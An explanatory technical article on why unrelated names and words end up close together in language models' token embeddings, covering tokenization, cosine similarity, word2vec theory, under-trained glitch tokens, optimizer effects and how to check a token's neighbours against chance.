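# Why unrelated names and words cluster in language models' token embeddings, and how to trace the clusters to training text

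## Token embeddings and what makes a cluster spurious

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens may be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. Software first cuts the text into tokens, and the model then replaces each one with a fixed vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers called the token embedding. The vectors nearest to a given token's vector mostly belong to related tokens, such as other spellings of the same word or other members of the same category. Occasionally, two unrelated surnames are close together, or a surname is close to an ordinary noun. Whether this closeness means anything depends on what the vectors are and how one measures nearness.

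### From text to tokens

Many current models build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words into smaller units. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several. In the paper's toy dictionary of *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, four merges produce the symbols *low* and a word-final *er*. The word *lower*, which is not in the dictionary, is then split into two tokens, *low* and *er*.

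GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the word. Hugging Face, which distributes models and the software to run them, warns in its documentation that a word is therefore encoded differently at the start of a text than after a space. If the vocabulary contains a name both with and without the leading space, the two versions have separate IDs and separate vectors. Sometimes it contains only one version. andrea's Stack Overflow question *bart tokenizer tokenises same word differently* gives an example from BART, a model whose tokenizer handles spaces the same way. " Thames" after another word is a single token, but "Thames" at the start of a text is split into *Th* and *ames*, so looking up the name without its space finds only the two fragments.

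Tokenizers split names more often than common words. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names, drawn mainly from Florida's voter register, through the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 of them, under 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. For example, a tokenizer can keep *Emily* whole but split *Emilee* into *Emi* and *lee*. Among the 7,469 more frequent names that they analysed further, an increase of one standard deviation in the log of the number of people with the name nearly tripled the odds that at least one tokenizer kept it whole, while an increase of one standard deviation in the name's length roughly halved those odds. Names that more people have also seem to appear more often in text, though the two counts are not the same. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*,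 counted 608 names in Wikipedia and a corpus of books and found that single-token names occur more often on average than split ones.

A name that the tokenizer splits into pieces has no embedding of its own, only embeddings for the pieces. All words that contain the piece *lee* share its vector, so the neighbours of *lee* are poor evidence about Emilee. Any cluster of names in an embedding matrix is therefore drawn only from the names that aren't split, a small and mostly well-known selection.

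### The embedding and unembedding matrices

A language model converts a token to a vector by looking it up in a table. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains that each token's number is a key that retrieves one row. In GPT-2, the token " the" is number 262, so the model fetches row 262. The table is called the embedding matrix, $W_E$, and has one row for each of the $V$ tokens and one column for each of the $d$ dimensions. In GPT-2 small it is 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million entries, close to a third of the model's 124 million parameters. These entries start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

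After its last layer, the model has a state $h$ of 768 numbers. It multiplies $h$ by a second matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, of shape $d \times V$ (768 × 50,257), to get one score per token. Each token's score is the dot product of $h$ with that token's column of $W_U$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A final function turns the scores into probabilities.

Tied embeddings use one matrix for both input and output by setting $W_U = W_E^{\top}$, so a token's row in $W_E$ is also its column in $W_U$. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma have tied embeddings, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 use two separate matrices. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and separate matrices from 8 billion upwards.

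Whether a model ties its input and output matrices matters when studying clusters. Lopardo and colleagues took a tied and an untied version of one open model, OLMo-1B, fitted a linear map from one matrix to another, and measured how well the vectors for the same token then lined up, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The tied matrix agreed with the untied model's output matrix at 0.719 and with its input matrix at only 0.525. The two versions were trained on different editions of the training text, so tying may not be the only cause of the difference, but a second pair of models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, showed the same pattern (0.637 against 0.507). A cluster in GPT-2's tied matrix therefore probably comes more from the places in the training text where the model has to predict those tokens than from how it uses them as input. An untied model has two matrices to search. They agree only moderately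 (0.574 in OLMo-1B), and a cluster in one may be missing from the other.

Both matrices are distinct from the vectors inside the network. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the token embeddings form the initial state $h^0$ and each layer $i$ adds a contribution, $h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$. The contribution depends on the surrounding text. The vectors for "Jordan" the country and "Jordan" the basketball player start from the same row and move apart as the layers add context. The row itself is fixed after training, so, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out, a relation between rows does not depend on the input and is relevant to everything the model computes.

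Sentence-embedding models also cause confusion, because their output is called an "embedding" too. Developers train these models to return one vector for a whole passage, so that a search engine can compare passages. Even when the input is a single surname, the vector has passed through many layers trained for a different goal, so it is not evidence about the surname's row in a language model's embedding matrix.

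### Cosine similarity and the centroid

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The denominator cancels out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors in the same direction score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

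The cosine between two token embeddings is hard to interpret without knowing the model's average. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) reports a mean cosine between pairs of tokens of 0.268 in GPT-2 small and 0.415 in Google's BERT. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports averages for six newer models, ranging from 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far above average in DeepSeek-V3-Base but below average in SmolLM2-135M.

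The averages are above zero because the vectors do not spread evenly around the origin. They share a common offset, and one can compute it as the centroid, the mean of all the rows:

$$c = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e_i$$

Shravan subtracts $c$ from every row before taking cosines, arguing that otherwise related and random pairs both look similar and the gap between them disappears. Cosines are easier to interpret where the offset is small. *Representational Capacity* (2026) plots the cosines of token pairs in several models and finds that most pairs are nearly perpendicular, with a long tail of higher cosines that contains the pairs with a real lexical or semantic relation.

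### Closeness of use

Linguists had a reason to expect such a tail long before language models existed. The distributional hypothesis holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Zellig Harris's 1954 work. The working version for embeddings is that tokens used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* gives the example of a sentence about hiring a pet sitter to feed an animal, where "dog" and "cat" fit the blank but "chair" does not. Next-token training produces small angles between the vectors of words that fit the same contexts because of how prediction errors adjust those vectors.

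"Similar contexts" can mean that two words occur near each other, or that they occur near the same other words without ever meeting. Zimmerman and colleagues distinguish the two, and the distinction also matters when reading a list of a token's neighbours. For six models, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) linked tokens with similar input embeddings into a network and traced the models' generated text through it. A token's close neighbours did not help predict which token came next. Some neighbours surely do occur side by side, as a first name and its surname may, but the better first guess about two close tokens is that one could replace the other in a sentence.

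A token's nearest neighbours can be mostly variants of the same word. When Shravan looked up *run* in recent models, the top five neighbours were all *run* capitalised or with a space or full stop in front, and *running* and *runner* did not appear. In the two word families where he trusts his measure most, such variants made up about two thirds of the top five. His paper proposes a replacement for learned embeddings, so he has an interest in showing their limits. However, the pattern is easy to check, and he found it in all six models.

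Antonyms can have token embeddings with a cosine as high as 0.7, so closeness doesn't show that two words mean the same thing. Almost any sentence about temperature, for example, will take either "hot" or "cold". Korun sorted the whole-word tokens of 11 models into 40 clusters per model and checked 231 pairs of opposites. Pairs in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, and pairs in different clusters had cosines of 0.40 to 0.50. The higher range overstates how close opposites are, because tokens are clustered by closeness. Still, even the pairs in different clusters were above GPT-2's average cosine of 0.268, though hardly above BERT's average.

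### Two kinds of spurious cluster

A spurious cluster is a group of tokens whose embeddings are close together even though the tokens' meanings do not explain it. Meaning is understood broadly here, so *hot* and *cold* are not a spurious pair, because both are about temperature, and neither are *run* and *Run*. Names are harder to classify because they have little meaning beyond their associations. Two common English women's names should be close because they fit the same sentences. A cluster of names is spurious only if its members are closer to one another than we would expect from their language, sex, period and similar traits. The term "spurious" refers to the apparent relation between the words, since the angles between their embeddings really are small.

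Some of these clusters are geometric artefacts that come from the similarity measure, the number of dimensions or a lack of training, rather than from contexts the tokens share. For example, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) uses token vectors computed from pictures of the characters and frozen before training. On a plot, the vectors form distinct groups by token length, because a long string squeezed into a fixed-size picture makes a denser image. Training text cannot have caused these groups, since the vectors never changed during training. In ordinary models, sources of artefacts include the common offset, hubs that appear in very many neighbour lists, and glitch tokens that training barely changed.

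Other clusters are corpus-driven, meaning that the tokens share contexts in the pretraining corpus that their dictionary meanings wouldn't predict. Suppose a picture agency prints the same caption format under hundreds of thousands of photographs, and the credit at the end is always one of two surnames. If both surnames are single tokens and rare elsewhere, most of what the model learns about either comes from that position in the caption, where both fit equally well. The resulting cluster reflects a real pattern in the text, even though the surnames are unrelated by family or origin.

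The two explanations call for different tests. Researchers can detect an artefact from the embedding matrix by subtracting the centroid, comparing the group with randomly drawn tokens of similar frequency, and checking whether the same group appears in a model trained from a different random initialisation. Searching the corpus at this stage can mislead, because almost any two familiar names appear together somewhere in trillions of tokens, and a page that mentions both looks like an explanation. Researchers can use the matrix to show that a cluster is unlikely to be an accident, but not to identify the text responsible. To trace the cluster to its source, they have to count the contexts the tokens share or, better, train a model without the suspected documents.

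Nayeem and Rafiei compared the pattern of similarities among 7,460 first names, each a single token in all the open models they studied. Their score, which reaches 1 when two models have identical patterns, averaged 0.694 for models of the same family and 0.544 for models of different families. Accidents of a single training run would not produce that much agreement between separately built models. But broad divisions, such as that between men's and women's names, could account for a good part of it, and so could the web text that most developers share, so the average does not establish that any particular cluster is genuine. It makes sense to run the tests on the embedding matrix before searching the corpus, because the tests take minutes and a search can take weeks. If a cluster disappears when one subtracts the centroid, there is no source text to look for.

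## Why training places unrelated tokens close together

Next-token training can place unrelated tokens close together for several reasons. The tokens may fit the same contexts, or most of the contexts for each may come from a single page that was copied many times. They may also be so rare that training barely separates them. Shared spelling can contribute too, when two tokens share letters or two words share a piece. Shared contexts and copied pages produce corpus-driven clusters, while too little training produces geometric artefacts. More than one of these causes can affect the same token.

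### Shared contexts

The exact account of how contexts shape vectors began with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the words within a few positions of it. It has none of a language model's layers, which makes it simple enough to solve on paper. The solution involves pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often a word $w$ and a context word $c$ occur together than they would by chance:

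$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

PMI is zero if $c$ is as common near $w$ as it is elsewhere, positive if it is more common there, and negative if it is less common. Suppose the word *Images* has a probability of 0.0005 across a corpus but follows each of two photographers' surnames with probability 0.05. The ratio is 100, so the PMI of *Images* with either surname is log₂(100), or about 6.6. The calculation uses one surname at a time, so the two surnames don't have to appear in the same text.

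Word2vec learns two vectors for every word, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context. The usual version raises the dot product of pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for pairs made with $k$ randomly drawn contexts. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times a pair occurs, $|D|$ the number of all pairs, and $x$ the dot product of the two vectors. The part of the objective that concerns this pair is

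$$\ell(x) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term grows with $x$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{x}$ as the ratio of the two coefficients, and taking logarithms gives

$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

Word2vec therefore factorizes a huge matrix of PMI values, each shifted by the same constant, with a row for each word and a column for each context. It approximates this matrix as the product of two much thinner ones, without building the full matrix.

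In natural logarithms, the PMI in the example is 4.6. With $k = 5$, the vectors of both surnames must have a dot product of 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0 with the context vector of *Images*. This one equation still lets the two vectors differ in every other direction. Each further context that has the same PMI with both surnames adds another equation. If the PMIs match for all contexts, $(\vec{w}_1 - \vec{w}_2)\cdot\vec{c} = 0$ for every $\vec{c}$, and if the context vectors also span the whole space, the two surname vectors must be identical. A single shared phrase therefore does little to make the vectors similar unless it accounts for much of what the corpus contains about both names.

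The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of the table. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. At $k = 5$, the objective was 39.3% away from its theoretical optimum with 100 dimensions and 7.13% away with 1,000. With too few dimensions, some entries are wrong, and errors on frequent pairs move the objective further from its optimum because each pair's count multiplies its term.

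### From word2vec to language models

A language model predicts the next token from everything before it, in order, so a table of word pairs no longer describes its task. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a different table, $S$. It has a row for each token and a column for each distinct context, and an entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred table, $\tilde{S}$. They then apply a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a ranked set of patterns:

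$$\tilde{S} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W \propto U\Sigma^{1/2}R$$

Here $W$ holds the output vectors, one row per token, at the end of a very long training run. The matrix $R$ only rotates the space, so it doesn't change the angles between tokens. The rows of $U$ and the strengths in $\Sigma$ determine those angles, and both come from the text. This builds on a theorem from *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024). The dot product of two rows of $S$ counts the contexts that both tokens can follow, a fact used in one of the paper's proofs. Two surnames that can follow exactly the same contexts have identical rows in $S$ and end up with identical vectors, as in word2vec.

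The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, which no ordinary language model has. GPT-2 small, for example, has only 768 dimensions. The theory also treats the state that represents each context as freely adjustable, but a real network has to compute it. The proof that $\tilde{S}$ can be used in place of the limit of training covers only symmetric cases, and only experiments support its use in other cases.

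In those experiments, Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts from TinyStories, a corpus of short children's stories. The leading patterns of $\tilde{S}$ sorted the words into groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Names in such stories can fill the same places in a sentence, whoever the characters are. The researchers also found groups with recognisable meanings in GPT-2's output matrix. Building $\tilde{S}$ for GPT-2's training text would have taken too much computation, so they decomposed the model's own embeddings instead. This shows that GPT-2 has such groups, but not that the table of contexts produced them.

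Their account of the order of learning may explain why some pairs of rare names are close together. Patterns with larger singular values appear earlier in training. A small transformer separated animals from plants by its 20th pass over the data, but took between 40 and 200 passes to learn finer distinctions such as which organisms live in water. In another test, two classes of outputs appeared in many contexts and two in only one context each. The model began to separate the common classes at step 13 and to recognise the rare ones around step 30, but it confused the two rare classes with each other until about step 55. Two rare surnames could similarly be close together if training gave both the direction that surnames share but included too few further examples to move them apart.

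*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that tokens can end up close together without appearing near each other in text. In many embedding spaces, the months of the year form a circle, with neighbouring months side by side. The researchers took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia, closely related to the PMI matrix, and removed every entry that paired one month with another. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from what was left. The months still formed a circle in the right order (*May* was left out because it has other uses).

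The information about the order of the months came from the rest of the vocabulary. *Ski* occurs more with *December* than with *August*, while *beach* does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not. In the paper's model of this effect, the seasonal pattern gets stronger with more seasonal words, so deleting a fixed set of 144 entries between months matters less as the vocabulary grows.

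Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings only. They find similar shapes in large language models, but there they examine internal representations that depend on context as well as the rows of the embedding matrix. Their result is still useful for predicting what deleting text and retraining will do. If two names are close because thousands of words associate both with the same country or decade, removing every page that mentions both names will probably leave them close. If they are close because of a single caption format, few other words link them, so removing the captions should separate them.

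### Repeated text

Copies of a page can make an accidental context look typical. Suppose a name occurs 20 times in varied text and 1,000 times in copies of one page, so that the copies supply 98% of its occurrences. If *Images* follows the name on that page, the probability of *Images* after the name is at least 0.98, and with the same base rate of 0.0005 the PMI rises to about 10.9. A second name in a similar position on the page, such as the next entry in a list of credits, has nearly the same contexts. The 20 varied occurrences of each name may have nothing in common, but they have little influence on either vector.

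Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, would leave the name with 21 occurrences, one of them (4.8%) from the page. Its PMI with *Images* would fall only from 10.9 to 6.6, because a logarithm compresses large ratios and because even one joint occurrence raises PMI considerably when a name is rare. The pair's count would fall much further, from 1,000 to 1, and in Levy and Goldberg's objective an error on a pair adds less to the loss when the count is lower. With limited dimensions, word2vec could then ignore the page with almost no increase in loss and fit the name's varied contexts instead.

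Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory leads to a different prediction. An entry in its table $S$ is 1 whether a token follows a context once or a thousand times, so in the limit of endless training, extra copies of a page would not change the angles. Levy and Goldberg's weighting is probably the better guide for real models, because developers stop pretraining long before that limit and every copy of a page produces another update in the same direction. This is an inference from the mathematics of much simpler systems, though. It gives the direction in which deduplication should move an embedding, but the size of the movement in a language model would have to be measured.

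A filter that removes only exact copies will miss pages that differ in a date or page number, which have the same effect on the name's contexts. Deduplication can also replace one kind of spurious cluster with another. If developers build the tokenizer from text that still contains the copies, the name may be frequent enough to get its own token. The model then trains on the cleaned text, where the token occurs only 21 times, or never if a filter removes the page altogether.

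In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found large differences between models in the number of under-trained tokens, which fit this explanation. They ranked each model's tokens by signs of missing training, then prompted the model to repeat the 2% with the strongest signs. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178 among 993. Other differences between the models may contribute, but the mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's text is the obvious candidate.

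### Tokens that are never the right answer

A token with no training examples still moves. To see why, take the output step of a model, in which each token $v$ has an output vector $e_v$ and the model's final state is $h$. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, then the probabilities and the loss are

$$p_v = \frac{e^{\,e_v\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{\,e_j\cdot h}}, \qquad L = -\log p_t = -e_t\cdot h + \log\sum_j e^{\,e_j\cdot h}$$

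The derivative of the first term of $L$ with respect to $e_v$ is $-h$ if $v$ is the correct token and zero otherwise. The derivative of the second term is $p_v h$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v} = \big(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=t]\big)\,h$$

where the bracket $\mathbf{1}[v=t]$ equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each vector against its gradient. The correct token's vector therefore moves towards $h$, by an amount proportional to $1-p_t$, and every other vector moves away from $h$, by an amount proportional to its own probability.

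For a frequent token, the two kinds of movement alternate and settle into a balance. A token that is never the correct answer only ever moves away. With a simple optimizer and learning rate $\eta$, its total movement over training is

$$\Delta e_v = -\eta\sum_{\tau} p_v^{(\tau)}\,h^{(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ runs over all the predictions in training. The meaning of the token does not enter into this sum. If two such tokens receive similar small probabilities at each step, their sums are nearly equal, and both travel in the same direction away from a weighted average of the model's states.

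Two random starting vectors in hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. If both have length $r$ and training adds the same shift to both, perpendicular to each and of length $s$, their cosine similarity becomes $s^2/(s^2+r^2)$. A shift three times as long as the starting vectors raises the similarity to 0.9. An old username and a fragment of computer code could become near neighbours this way, even if no document in the corpus contains either.

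Land and Bartolo use this shared direction to detect tokens that were rarely or never seen in training. They average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, and measure how close other tokens are to that average. In OLMo, whose training text is public, this measure tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest tokens to the most common. The shared direction also lets the model give all these tokens very low scores at once, through a state that points the opposite way.

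A 2024 blog post, *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, found the same grouping in GPT-2's matrix without starting from a list of unused tokens. The post searched for a single state that, multiplied by the output matrix, would reproduce how often each token occurs in web text. The predicted frequencies were accurate for common tokens but consistently too high for tokens below a certain frequency, as if the matrix had a single group for all rare tokens. A plot also showed the rarest tokens clustered together. An untrained matrix showed no such pattern, so training had created it.

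Input embeddings behave differently when the model keeps a separate matrix for them. An input row is used only when its token appears in the text, so the row of an absent token has a gradient of zero. It keeps its random starting value unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the row towards zero by multiplying every entry by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so two absent tokens would still be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine near zero. But they would be very close by straight-line distance, since both are near the origin. Such tokens can therefore form a cluster by one measure and not the other, which is a good reason to compute both.

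### Adam and the common offset

Pushing all the wrong answers away from $h$ seems to explain why token embeddings have a common offset, and researchers long accepted the explanation. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that it is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all the output vectors cancel:

$$\sum_v \big(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=t]\big)\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0$$

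If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, their vectors move by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 times $h$. These changes sum to zero, so the average of the vectors, their centroid, stays where it is. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it cannot shift the centroid through the output layer.

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured these averages for token embeddings and found them roughly proportional to token frequency (the linear fits had an average $R^2$ of 0.85). If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam would therefore scale up its updates by about 100 times as much. Updates to rare tokens mostly push them away from $h$, and Adam magnifies those pushes more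 than the movement of common tokens towards $h$, so the updates no longer cancel and the centroid drifts.

To test this, they trained pairs of models that differed only in whether training used Coupled Adam, a variant that replaces the separate running averages of the embedding vectors with a single average over the vocabulary. In a model of 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the centroid's length from 82% of the average embedding length to 3%, and raised the correlation between word pairs' cosines and human similarity ratings from 0.05 to 0.57. In their largest test, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, the centroid's relative length fell from 41% to 14%, and the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

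These are controlled comparisons, so Adam's per-token scaling is clearly a major cause of the offset in models of this kind. It is not the only cause, because some offset remained in the larger models even with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the remaining offset comes from tied embeddings, but they did not test this. Their reason is that a tied row also receives gradients from its use as input, which their derivation leaves out.

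The drift affects the whole vocabulary, so subtracting the centroid removes most of it. The push on tokens that are never the correct next token is harder to remove, because a few hundred tokens barely affect an average over 50,000. If those tokens moved further than the rest, they will still be close together after the subtraction.

### The objection from tied embeddings

The first well-known clusters of this kind came from GPT-2. In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Most clusters made sense, but the tokens nearest to their centres were often the same few odd tokens, which were also the nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. Many of these were glitch tokens, the best known of which is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username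 with a leading space.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, objected that the clusters were an artefact of how OpenAI trained GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so tokens that cluster as inputs also cluster as outputs. A token that never occurs in the training text gets no gradient as an input, but it gets one as a wrong answer at every prediction. The clusters would then reflect how GPT-2 avoids producing these tokens, not how it reads them. Nanda believed GPT-3 had separate matrices, so he expected the clusters not to carry over to it. Outside researchers cannot check this directly because OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights.

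GPT-J provides an indirect test of whether under-trained tokens require tied embeddings, because it combines GPT-2's vocabulary with untied embeddings. If tying were necessary, GPT-J should have few or no under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 among 999 candidates in GPT-J, compared with 49 in GPT-2 Medium and 67 in GPT-2 XL, so the problem does not depend on tying. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-J's higher count does not mean that untying creates more under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo think the likely reason is that GPT-J's training text differs more than GPT-2's from the text used to build the tokenizer.

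The position of these tokens is harder to explain. *Mapping the semantic void*, an analysis of GPT-J's embedding space, reports that the centroid lies 1.718 from the origin and that all but about 500 of the 50,257 tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. An input row that had shrunk to zero would be 1.718 from the centroid, and one that had kept a random starting value would usually be further away. On Nanda's account, absent tokens in an untied model should therefore be among the furthest from the centroid, but Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens among the nearest.

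A bias term would reconcile the two, if GPT-J adds one learned vector to every input row and the published matrix already includes it. For a token absent from training, weight decay would remove everything except this common vector. The token would then lie near the centroid, which consists mostly of the same vector, even if the input and output embeddings were not tied and the token had never been a wrong answer. Its length would be about 1.7, compared with about 2 for most tokens, so a search for unusually short rows would still find it. One can check for this in the model's code, and it is worth doing so before interpreting distances from the origin in GPT-J's matrix.

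Nanda was right that the output gradient explains much of how the GPT-2 clusters look, but wrong to expect such clusters only in tied models. An untied model can also gather the tokens absent from its training data in one region, through a different mechanism. In both kinds of model, we can't learn anything about the text a glitch token came from by looking at its neighbours.

### Shared spelling

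Words can also seem related because the tokenizer builds them from the same pieces. In the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3, the French words *aspirine* and *morphine* both end in the token *ine*, so part of the input is identical. These two words are also related in meaning, since both name drugs. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (2025), asked whether sharing a token makes words seem more similar than their meanings justify.

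They used word pairs from a project on semantic priming, in which people recognise a word faster after reading a related one. The project provides 1,000 target words in each of 18 languages and pairs each one with a related and an unrelated word. They dropped English, where hardly any of the pairs shared a token. Of the 16,736 related pairs in the other 17 languages, 1,928 (11.5%) shared a token in GPT-4o and 2,395 (14.3%) shared one in Llama 3.

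They measured the similarity of each pair in three ways: GPT-4o's rating of how related the words are, the probability that GPT-4o picked the related word as the odd one out among three, and the cosine similarity of the words' vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared these with similarities from FastText, a successor to word2vec that gives each word a single vector. On all three measures, agreement with FastText was weaker for pairs that share a token, as would be expected if shared tokens distort a model's similarities.

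| Measure | Correlation with FastText, pairs that share a token | Correlation with FastText, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o relatedness rating | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3 vector similarity | 0.135 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4o odd one out | 0.264 | 0.381 |

A weaker correlation could have other causes, but as expected, among pairs with low FastText similarity, those that shared a token also got higher ratings and had more similar vectors. FastText builds its vectors partly from strings of letters, so it should already score similarly spelled words as somewhat alike, and the comparison may understate the effect.

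The Llama 3 result needs more careful interpretation than the GPT-4o results. Haslett and colleagues compared every token of one word with every token of the other and averaged the cosines. For *aspirine* and *morphine* this gives four cosines, one of which compares *ine* with itself. In the embedding matrix, that cosine would be exactly 1 and would add 0.25 to the average whatever the words mean. The study took its vectors from the twelfth of the model's 32 layers, so it measured similarity inside the network and not between rows of the embedding matrix. By that layer, context has already changed both copies of *ine*, but some of the increase in similarity probably still comes from the averaging.

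Not all of this similarity should be treated as error. People recognised a word faster after reading one that ended in the same token, and the benefit was greater than for other shared endings of the same length. Many of the pieces that a tokenizer selects by frequency are apparently also units that readers use.

The study has little bearing on clusters of whole-word tokens, because two surnames that are single tokens share no pieces, even if they look alike. But training still puts some information about spelling into the rows. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* reports that a linear probe can recover whether a token contains a given letter. The probe is a fixed direction in the embedding space, and the dot product of a token's row with it indicates whether the letter is present. Tokens with the same letters must therefore be somewhat similar along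 those directions. This similarity may be small even when the probe succeeds, and it would then hardly change a cosine computed over all 4,096 dimensions. When a name's neighbours are mostly names that look like it, it is reasonable to suspect that spelling is the cause. One can test this by comparing them with equally similar-looking tokens elsewhere in the vocabulary.

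## How to list a token's neighbours and check them against chance

You can list a token's neighbours with a few lines of code by computing the cosine between its vector and every other token's vector and sorting the results. Some choices in this procedure can make a cluster appear or disappear. The list also needs a comparison with chance, because people can find a theme in almost any ten words.

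### Choosing the vectors

A model with tied embeddings has only one matrix to search. In an untied model, the unembedding is the better place to start, because it reflects the contexts in which the model has to predict each token and because it seems to vary less between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compares models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results between models. Among the untied Llama 3 models (8, 11 and 70 billion parameters), the correlations were high for the unembeddings and low for the embeddings.

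The input matrix can still be useful despite the low correlations. Nearly all of the 200 million pairs are of unrelated tokens, and small random differences in their cosines can obscure agreement on the few related pairs. The researchers also expressed each token's vector as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Across the Llama 3 family, these weights were very similar for most tokens in both matrices. Chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 correlated almost perfectly with their base models, so either version can be used.

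Just before multiplying by the unembedding, models such as GPT-2 and Llama rescale the state $h$ and multiply each of its entries by a learned weight. Comparing tokens as the model scores them therefore means multiplying the entries of each token's unembedding vector by the same weights. McCormick (2025), in practical notes on comparing vectors with a model's vocabulary, also warns that the normalisation needs care.

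The next choice is whether to use the token with or without a leading space. The form without the space occurs more in usernames, in code and at the start of lines. Listing the neighbours of both forms is useful because an unexpected neighbour that appears in both lists is less likely to be an accident, since training adjusted the two vectors largely on different text.

Variants of one word can also fill a list. *Representational Capacity* describes tokens that are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, typically the capitalised or inflected forms of the same word. One remedy is to merge neighbours that differ only in capitals, spaces or punctuation before taking the first ten.

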